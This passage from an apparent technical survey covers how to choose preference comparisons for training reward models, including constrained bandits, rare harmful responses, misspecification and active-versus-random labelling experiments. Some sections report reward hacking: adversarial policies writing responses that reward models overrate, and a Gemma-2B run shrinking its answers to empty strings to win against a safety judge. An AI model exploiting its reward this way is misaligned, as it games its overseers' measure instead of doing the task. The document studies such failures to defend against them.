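In the example with three features and three pairs, suppose feature 3 is now a hazard, such as how much a response helps someone who wants to misuse a medicine. A team must make two decisions with the same 900 labels. The first is which of two policies with c = (1, −1, 0) is better. The policies are equally hazardous on average, and one is truly better by 0.2 points. The second is whether one unit of the hazard is acceptable, which depends on whether θ₃ is above or below a limit. The true θ₃ is 0.3 away from that limit.

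| Design | Variance of the policy difference × n | Chance of choosing the worse policy | Variance of the hazard's weight × n | Chance of misjudging the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 9 | 2.3% | unbounded | 50% |
| D and G | 15 | 6.1% | 48 | 9.7% |
| A | 21 | 9.5% | 28 | 4.4% |
| E | 42 | 18% | 21 | 2.5% |
| All labels on pair 3 | unbounded | 50% | 16 | 1.2% |

The designs rank in the reverse order for the hazard as for the policy choice. The c-optimal design includes no questions about the hazard, because no answer about θ₃ could change which of two equally hazardous policies is better. An answer could change whether the team should release either policy, but releasing neither was not among the options.

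If the team gives half its labels to the c-optimal design and half to pair 3, both variances are twice their minimums, at 18 and 32. The chance of a mistake is then 7.9% for the policy and 5.6% for the hazard.

### A response too rare to count

The weighted trace criterion has a different weakness: it assigns few labels to dangerous responses that the best policy rarely gives. Under a KL penalty, it weights an error in the reward difference between two responses by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the best policy gives the first one. If the first response is dangerous and p is 0.0001, the weight is about 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for two responses that the policy gives equally often. The optimal share of labels grows with the square root of the weight, so the pair with the dangerous response gets a fiftieth as many labels as an evenly split pair. In a pool of ten evenly split pairs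 and this one, each with its own feature, it would get two labels out of 1,000. If each label is a numerical rating of the reward difference with unit-variance noise, there is a 10% chance that the team overrates the dangerous response by 0.9 points or more.

The table shows the effects of such errors at β = 0.1. The third column uses the earlier formula for small errors, and the last uses Han and colleagues' exact identity.

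| Error δ in the dangerous response's reward | Its probability after training | Regret by the formula | Exact regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.00000001 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 0.00005 | 0.0004 |
| 0.6 | 3.9% | 0.0002 | 0.019 |
| 0.9 | 45% | 0.0004 | 0.34 |

An error of 0.9 multiplies the odds of the dangerous response by e⁹, about 8,100, so the policy gives it almost half the time. The exact regret is about 850 times what the formula predicts. The formula also assigns the same regret to overrating and underrating, although underrating a response the policy should avoid adds almost no regret.

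Average squared error is a poor measure of the risk from a rare and dangerous response. That risk depends on whether the reward model might overrate the response beyond the threshold at which the policy becomes likely to produce it.

### Finding the best option within a limit

*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) studies how to choose tests when a constraint can only be learned by testing. In one example, a firm wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of customers like. It can calculate the calories of every recipe, but it has to run trials to learn what customers like.

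Let x be the feature vector of an option, and let hᵀx be the amount by which its harm exceeds the limit, so an option is acceptable if hᵀx ≤ 0. The learner knows each option's reward but not h. Each test of an option yields hᵀx plus noise. With normal noise of variance one and a required confidence of 1 − δ, a design needs on average at least

2 log(1/(2.4δ)) · maxₓ xᵀM⁻¹x / (hᵀx)²

tests, where M is the design's average of xxᵀ. The maximum runs only over options whose reward is at least that of the best acceptable one.

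The proof is based on the smallest change in h that would change the correct answer. Such a change either moves the best acceptable option beyond the limit or moves an option with a higher reward within it. The design has to rule out both. The ratio resembles the one in gap-weighted designs, except that the gap is the distance to the limit instead of to the best option.

If C is the smallest distance between any option and the limit, the best design reduces the maximum to at most d/C². The maximum equals d/C² when each option requires its own tests, all options are equally close to the limit, and none has a low enough reward to ignore. A G-optimal design, which Lindner and colleagues call G-allocation, needs on the order of d/C² tests on every problem because it reduces uncertainty about all options equally. It therefore matches the lower bound only in the worst case.

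Another of their examples has one option just inside the limit and one just outside it, at distance 0.05, while every other option is clearly acceptable but has a low reward. With ten features, a design that tests only the two close options gives a maximum of 400. The G-optimal design uses nine tenths of its tests on features that don't matter and gives a maximum of 4,000.

Their algorithm, adaptive constraint learning (ACOL), avoids most of this waste by working in rounds:

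1. Treat every option as in doubt at the start.
2. Compute the design that minimizes the largest variance of hᵀx among the options in doubt, and run enough tests to halve the width of their confidence intervals.
3. Fit h to the new answers only, as RAGE does.
4. Settle every option whose interval lies wholly on one side of the limit, and drop every option whose reward is below that of the best acceptable option found so far.
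5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no option is in doubt, then return the acceptable option with the highest reward.

When Lindner and colleagues added irrelevant features to the example, ACOL needed no more tests, while G-allocation and uniform sampling needed more and more.

Lindner and colleagues also applied ACOL to a simulated car that had to keep a target speed while respecting six rules, such as staying on the road and away from other cars. It learned from simulated yes-or-no answers. ACOL needed fewer answers than any other method with a guarantee, but still about 100,000. A greedy version with narrower confidence intervals needed about 1,000 and still found the right controller. They could tell how narrow the intervals could safely be because they knew the right controller in advance, which a real team would not.

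A learned limit also transferred better than a learned penalty. When the task changed to pulling over, a penalty tuned for the original task was so strong that the car never did so. When three vehicles blocked the road, the car with the penalty tried to squeeze between them to keep its speed, while the car with the limit stopped.

When the label budget is fixed in advance, as it often is, *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) presents an algorithm whose chance of error falls at the best possible exponential rate. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) considers constraints on a whole policy. The difficulty of that problem depends on which constraints are binding at the optimum, so errors in the estimated constraints make it harder to identify the best policy exactly.

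### Preference labels cannot locate a limit by themselves

These designs need an extra step when applied to preference labels, which reveal only differences between responses. If people say which of two responses is more harmful, a team still can't tell whether either exceeds the limit. The team could include a reference response that lies exactly at the limit, or ask directly whether each response is acceptable. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that the developers of Llama collected preferences about helpfulness and safety separately, and recorded whether one, both or neither of the responses was safe.

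A limit on average harm is easier to enforce but gives weaker protection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) fits a cost model to comparisons of harm and requires an upper confidence bound on the policy's expected cost to stay within a limit. The bound accounts for sampling error in that average, but a policy that meets the limit can still, in rare cases, give a response whose cost is far above it.

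### Proving an option unsafe or proving it inferior

Usually the team is unsure about helpfulness as well as harm. Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, consider a learner that gets a noisy measure of both from every test and must find the most valuable safe option. The learner can rule out an option by showing either that the option is unsafe or that a safe option is better, whichever is easier to prove.

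They illustrate this with three options, though the numbers here are added. Option 1 is the best and lies 0.5 inside the safety limit. Option 2 is 0.05 less valuable than option 1 and lies 0.5 outside the limit. Option 3 is 0.5 less valuable than option 1 and lies 0.05 outside the limit. Detecting a gap of size g takes on the order of 1/g² tests. Ignoring constants, a learner that confirms option 1 is safe, rejects option 2 as unsafe and rejects option 3 as less valuable needs 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 tests. A learner that first determines whether each option is safe needs 4 + 4 + 400 = 408, and one that first ranks them by value needs about as many.

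Camilleri and colleagues propose an algorithm, BESIDE, that alternates between two designs. The safety design minimizes the variance of each option's own harm, xᵀM⁻¹x. The difference design, the type used to separate policies, minimizes the variance of the difference in value between each option and a safe one. They prove that neither is enough alone. Suppose two options differ greatly in the feature that determines value and hardly at all in the feature that determines harm, but the more valuable one is just over the harm limit and the other just under it. A difference design puts nearly all its tests on the value feature, so it takes many tests to establish that the more valuable option is unsafe. To reach a tolerance of ε, an algorithm that uses only difference designs needs on the order of 1/ε³ tests, while BESIDE needs 1/ε². On another problem, an algorithm that uses only safety designs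 needs 1/ε^1.5, while BESIDE needs 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, BESIDE needs fewer tests by factors of 100 and 10 respectively, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The exact algorithm is too slow for large problems, so Camilleri and colleagues tested a simpler one that draws half its labels from each type of design. The task was to train an accurate classifier while limiting the share of false positives among its positive predictions. On census records and German credit data, the simpler algorithm needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach a given false-positive share or precision. The limit on false positives applies to an average over a data set, so the tests support dividing the labeling budget but do not show that doing so finds rare harms.

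Teams that label helpfulness and harm separately can reduce the number of labels further. In *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, Cai and Kandasamy (2025) let the learner choose before each test whether to measure performance or check one of several limits, as a drug company can test potency, solubility and toxicity in separate experiments. An option is safe only if it passes every limit, so one violation is enough to dismiss it. If an option is 0.1 away from each of ten limits, proving it safe takes on the order of 1,000 tests, while proving it unsafe takes on the order of 100. Their algorithm matches the lower bound on the number of tests as the required confidence rises.

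All these learners are allowed to test unsafe options. Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023), in *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, require every test to be safe too, as when a telecommunications company tries out settings on working base stations. Their learner needs an extra phase of cautious exploration, which requires more tests. A team that collects labels before release doesn't need this extra phase, except perhaps to spare its labellers the worst material.

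### When harm costs more than lost helpfulness

Value of information can include unequal losses, which affect which questions are worth asking. Suppose an assistant can answer or refuse a certain type of request. Refusing is worth zero, while answering gains one point if the request is harmless and loses L points if it is harmful. If q is the team's probability that the request is harmful, the assistant should answer only when q is below 1/(1 + L). A perfectly reliable label is worth the smaller of 1 − q, the helpfulness it could restore, and qL, the harm it could prevent.

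| Probability of harm, q | Value of a label, L = 1 | Value of a label, L = 100 | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 bits |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |

With equal losses, the most valuable label is for a request that is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, which information gain would also rank first. When the loss from harm is 100 times as large, the most valuable label is for a request that the team is 99% sure is harmless, which information gain would rank near the bottom.

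Noisy labels make this result much weaker. At q = 0.1% and L = 100, a label from someone who is wrong 5% of the time is worth 0.045 points. If the labeller is wrong 27% of the time, the label is worth nothing, because a verdict of "harmful" raises the probability of harm only to 0.27%, well below the 1% at which the assistant should start refusing. Reaching that threshold would take three such verdicts in a row from independent labellers. For rare hazards, a team may therefore do better to buy several labels on the same case, or one from an expert, than to spread single labels over many cases.

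A higher L doesn't make every label about harm more valuable, because once L is large enough, the assistant refuses, and the label is worth only the helpfulness it might restore. Developers face losses from both harm and reduced helpfulness. *Decoding Alignment* quotes the developers of Llama 3, who ran experiments to find the best ratio of adversarial, borderline and helpfulness examples, balancing refusals against violations of their safety policies.

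The calculation also depends on q, which is a belief. A team that has never imagined a hazard implicitly sets q to zero, and then no value of L will make the question worth asking.

### Failures that are missing from the pool

A design can include only pairs from the candidate pool, so no selection criterion can pick out a failure that the pool lacks. If a failure occurs with probability p, the chance that n random samples contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once n reaches about 3/p, which is 30,000 samples for p = 0.0001. At that rate, a pool with eight responses per prompt has about a 0.08% chance of containing the failure for a given prompt.

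Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how often such rare failures occur. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training), and used an automatic judge to detect harmful responses. They first took the most probable response to each request, then drew 10,000 random ones.

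| Model | Requests with a harmful response, most probable response only | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Brute-force sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sample from a less safe version of the model. They make harmful responses more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, and keep this version close to the original, for instance by switching back after the first few tokens. They then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of about 0.0001.

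The same samples could fill a candidate pool with harmful responses that the original model can produce. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, each label depends only on the two responses shown, so a team could fit a reward model to these samples without weighting them.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test set to predict how risky the worst prompt in a far larger set will be. The method estimates the probability that each test prompt produces a given harmful behaviour, transforms the ten highest values using extreme-value theory, then fits a line to them and extends it to the larger set. When the worst of 90,000 prompts was predicted from 900, the forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. A team can use such a forecast to see that its pool is too small, and can start labelling with the riskiest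 prompts in the test set. The method assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test set contains, so it can't predict the risk from new kinds of request.

Training can make a failure easier to find. Once the trained policy gives the dangerous response from the earlier table 45% of the time, six samples on that prompt will include it at least once with a probability above 95%. This is a good reason to keep some labels for responses from the trained policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) similarly uses 18,000 queries to train a cost model in advance for simulated control tasks and keeps 2,000 for behaviour that appears while the policy is learning. A failure that training does not amplify stays rare, but at a rate of 0.0001 it would still occur about 1,000 times in ten million answers.

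### Building cases that nobody has sampled

Instead of waiting for a failure, a team can construct candidates. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, train a model of the environment and use it to synthesize behaviour that no agent has yet tried. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. They would have liked to choose behaviour by its value of information, but they could not compute it and did not know where the agent would later operate. Their method, ReQueST, instead synthesizes four kinds of behaviour:

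- behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees;
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which may expose overrating;
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds unsafe examples;
- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far.

In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and later started in the opposite corner, near a trap. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Baselines limited to queries about places the training agent had visited recognized none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

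Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task so that the baselines would rarely reach the trap. When they let a baseline ask about random positions anywhere on the map, ReQueST still learned faster, but most of its original advantage seems to have come from being able to ask about the trap at all. In a car-racing game, though, ReQueST clearly beat random sampling from the same environment model. It worked best there when the synthesized behaviour was realistic, whereas in the navigation task it needed to synthesize behaviour the agent couldn't actually produce. All the users were simulated, so the tests don't show how well people judge strange situations.

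For language models, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) searches directly for overrated responses. It trains an adversarial policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. This worked more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. Some of the highly rated responses had no punctuation, or had random text in the middle.

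They add about 1,000 such responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response that they mark as better, and repeat the process. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies could then train for three times as many steps before starting to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The pairs need no human labels, but the method assumes that the adversarial response is worse. The search would miss any mistake that both reward models share, and a response without punctuation is poor but not dangerous.

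Their data also help explain the mixed record of ensemble disagreement. Disagreement between the two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among adversarial ones (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore better for finding gross errors than for choosing between ordinary pairs.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) finds responses that the reward model scores wrongly, such as good responses with low scores, and adds them to the training data. It finds them by steering a policy that already follows people's preferences, so it needs no adversarial training run. On two data sets that include harmful dialogue, this made the reward model more robust without making it less accurate. However, the errors that matter for safety are overrated responses, since low scores for good responses reduce helpfulness instead.

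### Broad designs as insurance

Defenders of broad designs can reply that a team trying to learn about the whole reward will find hazards it never thought to look for. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) provides the best evidence for this. In its method, an engineer sets the reward weights for a simulated car in a few traffic scenes, and an algorithm then proposes the scene with the largest expected information gain about the true weights. In most of the scenes it proposed, the current reward made the car behave badly, even though the algorithm does not look for failures.

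When fourteen robotics experts used the method, their final rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions, in new scenes than the rewards they designed using random scenes or the most crowded ones. Some of the proposed scenes showed near misses that broke none of the seven rules He and Dragan had written to detect bad driving, so a search for rule violations would not have found them. The method assumes that the development scenes include everything the car will meet on the road. If they don't, He and Dragan warn, the car may fail in ways nobody anticipated.

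*DOG-DPO* (2026) supports the same reply for language models. It selects safety comparisons that cover as many distinct directions in feature space as possible, much as a D-optimal design would. Training on the 11.6% of available pairs it selected recovered most of the safety gains from training on all of them, across six benchmarks and two base models. Such benchmarks measure how often a model fails on a fixed set of prompts, so they could easily miss a failure with a probability of 0.0001.

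In the three-feature example, switching entirely from the c-optimal to the D-optimal design raises the variance of the policy comparison from 9/n to 15/n and limits the variance of the hazard's weight to 48/n. Giving 90% of the labels to the c-optimal design and 10% to the D-optimal one raises the comparison's variance only to 9.3/n, but the variance of the hazard's weight is then 480/n. With 900 labels, the standard error of that weight is 0.73, too large to detect a margin of 0.3.

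If the team can name the hazard, it should put the reserved 10% on pair 3. The two variances are then 10/n and 160/n, so the hazard's variance falls by two thirds while the comparison's rises by 7%. With thousands of features, the difference would be much larger, because a broad design must spread its 10% across all of them. A broad reserve is worthwhile mainly for hazards that nobody has named yet, and only if the pool contains comparisons that bear on them.

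## When the designs' assumptions fail in language-model training

Most of the results so far assume a reward that is linear in fixed features, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, a pool that contains whatever the policy will do, and an optimizer that does not exploit the reward model's mistakes. Language-model training violates all four assumptions to some degree. How much harm this does depends on the rule used to choose which comparisons to label.

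### A reward that is not quite linear

Suppose the best linear reward predicts the true difference within every pair only to within ε. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, work out what a G-optimal design does in this case. Let εᵢ be the part of pair i's true difference that the linear reward misses. When people answer with numbers, the fit turns these leftovers into an error in any prediction vᵀθ̂ of

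Σᵢ λᵢ εᵢ vᵀM⁻¹zᵢ,

which is at most ε√(vᵀM⁻¹v). Under a G-optimal design, this limit is at most ε√d for every pair in the pool. With 4,096 features and ε = 0.01, a predicted difference can be wrong by 0.64 points, and no number of labels will correct it.

With unit noise, the standard error of the same prediction is √(vᵀM⁻¹v/n), so the limit on the bias exceeds the standard error once n passes 1/ε², or 10,000 labels here. The same bias formula covers c-optimality. Under the weighted trace criterion, misspecification adds at most about ε² tr(W M⁻¹) to regret. Minimizing any of these criteria also limits the damage from misspecification, but the limit can still be too loose to help. In the earlier contest between two policies with c = (1, −1, 0), the c-optimal design allows a bias of up to 3ε. If the better policy leads by 0.2 points, an ε of 0.07 is enough to make the worse one win, however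 many labels the team buys.

No method avoids the factor √d on every pool. Lattimore and colleagues show that, even with noise-free answers, some enormous pools with 4,096 features would require more than 10⁵⁵ queries to find an option within 2ε of the best. For a tolerance of 10ε, the same lower bound falls to about 80 queries, so it is prohibitive only when the tolerance is close to ε.

The factor disappears for average error if the team draws the labeled pairs from the same distribution it averages over. The expected squared error is then of order d/n + ε². This gives random sampling an advantage that optimal-design theory leaves out. For example, suppose each additional unit of detail improves a response less than the last. In 90% of pairs, the responses differ by one unit of detail and the more detailed one is better by 1 point. In the other 10%, they differ by four units and the more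 detailed one is better by 2 points. A D-optimal design for a single linear weight labels only the pairs that differ by four units and estimates 0.5 points per unit, which is half the true difference for 90% of the pool. Random sampling estimates 0.68 points per unit and has an average squared error of 0.14, compared with 0.23 for the D-optimal design.

The D-optimal labels in this example also don't show that the linear model is wrong, because one weight fits them perfectly. The same is true of any design that labels only d independent pairs, including most of those in the three-feature example. A team can check for this error by labelling some randomly chosen pairs and testing the fitted reward on them. This check matters most when the team chooses pairs by value of information, because its calculated uncertainty keeps shrinking as if the linear model were true, and it may stop collecting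 labels too early.

### Features that change as the model trains

Most designs use features from a language model's last hidden layer, computed before labelling. But developers often train the whole reward model on the labels, as Liu and colleagues describe, which changes the features. The information matrix they optimized was then computed from features that the trained model no longer uses.

If training only multiplies all feature vectors by the same invertible matrix, the effect is like a change of units. This matters for A- and E-optimality but not for the other criteria.

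Designs based on a model's initial features can fail when training separates responses that those features barely distinguish. Suppose the hidden layer initially represents a sincere apology and a sarcastic one almost identically. Their comparison vector is close to zero, so a D-optimal design gives the pair almost no labels. A reward model trained end to end could have learned the difference, but only with those missing labels. A c-optimal design is at greater risk because it may collect no labels outside the direction of c.

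Freezing the hidden layers removes the drift but brings back the misspecification error, because a frozen layer may not represent what people care about. The alternative is to label in batches and recompute the features before each batch, as ActiveDPO does with its gradients. The first batch still relies on the untrained features, which is a good reason to choose much of it at random.

### Noise and bias on near-ties

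Under the Bradley–Terry model, a team that labels one pair of responses repeatedly needs about six labels to establish with 95% confidence which is better if their scores differ by 2 points, and about 1,100 if they differ by 0.1. Gap-weighted designs use most of their labels on such near-ties, so they depend most on the model being right when two responses are almost equally good.

Careless answers do limited damage when the two options are nearly tied. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a near-tie needs about 1.2 times as many labels. The distortion is larger for lopsided pairs. A fit that ignores the random answers would estimate a true difference of 5 points as 2.8, and its estimate from repeated labels on one pair would level off at 2.9, however large the true difference. Designs that favour lopsided pairs, such as the D-optimal design for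 a single feature, should therefore include random answers in the model.

Systematic bias is worse for near-ties. Suppose labellers' preference for long responses adds 0.2 to the log-odds of the longer one. If the longer response is really 0.1 points worse, 1,100 labels will probably convince the team that it is better. The same bias would not change the ranking of a pair separated by 2 points. A gap-weighted design therefore moves the budget to the pairs whose ranking a small bias can reverse.

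Such pairs appear to be common in real preference data. In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues scored the pairs in several open data sets with an independent reward model. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the response marked as preferred scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They suggest that some choices were arbitrary or concerned nearly identical responses. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes. Still, when Djuhera and colleagues combined the data sets and filtered out noisy and redundant pairs, the resulting set was 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original sets, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

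A team can let people answer "tie" and stop labelling a pair once it is confident that the gap between the two responses is below some tolerance. It also helps to separate uncertainty that more data would reduce from disagreement that would remain. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use only the reducible uncertainty to decide which pairs to send to a stronger judge, because even a strong judge adds little on a toss-up.

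A design can waste labels on finding out which of two answers people prefer when a reward model should treat them as equally good, such as "red" and "green" for a prompt that asks for a colour of the rainbow. *RewardBench 2* (2025), by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, includes questions of this kind. A reward model scores well on them if it rates every correct answer above every wrong one, by a wider margin than the spread among the correct ones.

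### Responses outside the pool

A reward model can have a low average error and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose it overrates one class of responses by ten points and is exact on all others. If that class makes up a thousandth of the labelled responses, the average error is 0.01. A policy that shifts to producing only responses from this class can lose up to ten points of true reward.

Regret is at most 2C times the average error if neither the best policy nor the trained one gives any response more than C times its probability in the labelled data. In the example, C is 1,000 and the bound is 20 points, so it offers no protection. When the labelled responses come from the reference policy, the KL penalty caps C at e^(R/β), where R is the range of the estimated rewards. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that cap is about 22,000. Low training error therefore gives little assurance of low regret unless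 β is large or the responses to be labelled are sampled from the policy as it changes.

G-optimal designs cover the overrated class if the pool contains it, however rare it is. The weighted trace criterion gives the class few labels if the best policy rarely produces responses from it. C-optimal designs and value of information cover it only if at least one candidate policy produces such responses. None of these rules helps with a response that is not in the pool, whether it is odd or one of the rare harmful responses discussed earlier.

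The remedy is to add responses from the policy about to be trained. To test how many to add, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback, varying the share of response pairs, from none to all, that came from their initial policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Another reward model labeled the pairs.

| Share of pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the data set's responses | Variance of the scores |
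|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |

Replacing the last quarter raised accuracy on the policy's responses by 0.4 points and lowered it on the data set's by ten. A mixture looks like the better choice, especially for a team that may reuse the labels. Reward models that did well on the data set's responses and poorly on the policy's own tended to be bad for training, and policies trained on them were prone to exploit their errors.

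### What the optimizer does with errors

The regret formulas describe a policy that has fully optimized the estimated reward. Real training stops earlier, and the path the policy takes during training affects the result. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy-gradient training, in which the developer samples responses and raises the probability of those that score above the current average. The paper finds that some errors in the reward slow the policy's improvement, some have almost no effect, and some help.

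One example of a helpful reward-model error has one excellent response with true reward 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and many bad ones with −1. If the mediocre response is initially much more likely than the excellent one, training on the true reward first moves nearly all the probability to the mediocre response. Progress then almost stops, because the policy rarely samples anything else. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, training moves probability directly to the excellent one. The error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

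A design based on the cost matrix would count that error as a loss, so a lower weighted trace need not give a better policy after a fixed amount of training. This is a weak reason to collect wrong labels, since nobody knows in advance which errors will help.

Errors on responses that the initial policy rarely gives have little effect at first, because policy-gradient updates scale with a response's probability. But Shang and colleagues' guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues. An overrated response could stay rare through a short run but become dominant in a longer one, so finding no problem after one epoch is little evidence that none will appear by the tenth.

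The optimizer can also exploit a judge directly. In one of the runs discussed below, a Gemma-2B model's average response shrank from 206 characters to zero over 500 training steps, while its win rate against the starting model rose above 70%. The judge was a reward model built for safety, and an empty response is harmless. Choosing better pairs cannot fix a judge that scores empty responses highly, so a team has to catch the problem with a separate capability test, or limit it with a stronger KL penalty or earlier stopping.

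### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Many tests of label selection measure only the reward model's accuracy, so their usefulness depends on whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. It does when the policy simply picks the top-scoring response from a sample. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by using each to select the best of 16 responses, and accuracy on their benchmark predicted the results well. Under policy-gradient training, a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy.

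| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward | Measure of the reward model | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | Accuracy | 0.87 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Policy gradient, one epoch | Accuracy on the data set's responses | −0.51 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Policy gradient, one epoch | Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.28 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Policy gradient, one epoch | Variance of the scores | 0.83 |
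| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Policy gradient | Accuracy, in four versions | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful, because they come from a small set that includes a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores Razin and colleagues had deliberately squeezed together. An average of accuracy and variance predicted the improvement in true reward better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

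Malik and colleagues also trained policies with 17 of their reward models. Very poor reward models gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. A selection rule could therefore raise a reward model's score by almost 20 points without improving the policy. But performance dropped sharply when the reward model was trained on different prompts from the policy, or when the two came from different lines of fine-tuning. For example, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for training a policy from the Tulu 3 line, although both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Such mismatches made some of the highest-scoring reward models of little use.

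How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy also depends on the benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with policy quality. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes training a policy with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on an older multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) reports that, for reward models that write out their reasoning, policy performance had a correlation of 0.37 with the correctness of their verdicts and 0.95 with a score that also checked the reasoning.

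Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy metric by not penalising a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because training will not move towards that response. The modified metric usually predicted policy improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, though still weakly.

Zhao and Jun measured their gains by choosing the best of eight responses. Those gains probably carry over to filtering and best-of-N sampling, but given these findings, they are weaker evidence about a policy trained on the same reward.

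### Random pairs against active selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares trained policies rather than reward accuracy. In its online DPO setup, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, and a judge labels some of the pairs. The two methods differ only in how they choose those pairs. The active method keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses are most varied, as measured by entropy, and then picks the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. The baseline picks pairs at random.

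Oh and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B as policies. Each policy first learned from demonstrations and then trained for 625 steps, usually with three random seeds. They took 10,000 examples each from Anthropic's harmlessness data, Anthropic's helpfulness data and UltraFeedback. The judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), a safety model (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. They measured each policy's win rate against its starting point and the change in its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

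Active selection did not consistently beat random selection. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of data, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows eight of the 27, chosen to include the largest differences in both directions.

| Data | Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
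|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 ± 15.9 | 0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 97% | −11.5 ± 16.0 | −0.9 ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 79% | 97% | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 0.7 ± 0.2 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 93% | 72% | −1.6 ± 4.7 | −0.4 ± 0.2 |
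| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | 1.1 ± 0.6 | −9.4 ± 18.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 43% | 62% | −9.4 ± 15.8 | −9.5 ± 14.6 |

The clearest exception is Gemma-2B on the harmlessness data. With random pairs, some runs collapsed and lost much of the model's general ability, whereas active selection preserved it. The same happened to Llama-3.2-3B with the DeBERTa judge. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings. The evidence for this is thin, since a mean of −9.6 and a standard deviation of 15.9 over three seeds are about what one collapsed run and two normal ones would produce. On UltraFeedback, runs with active selection also collapsed, in one case where no runs with random pairs did.

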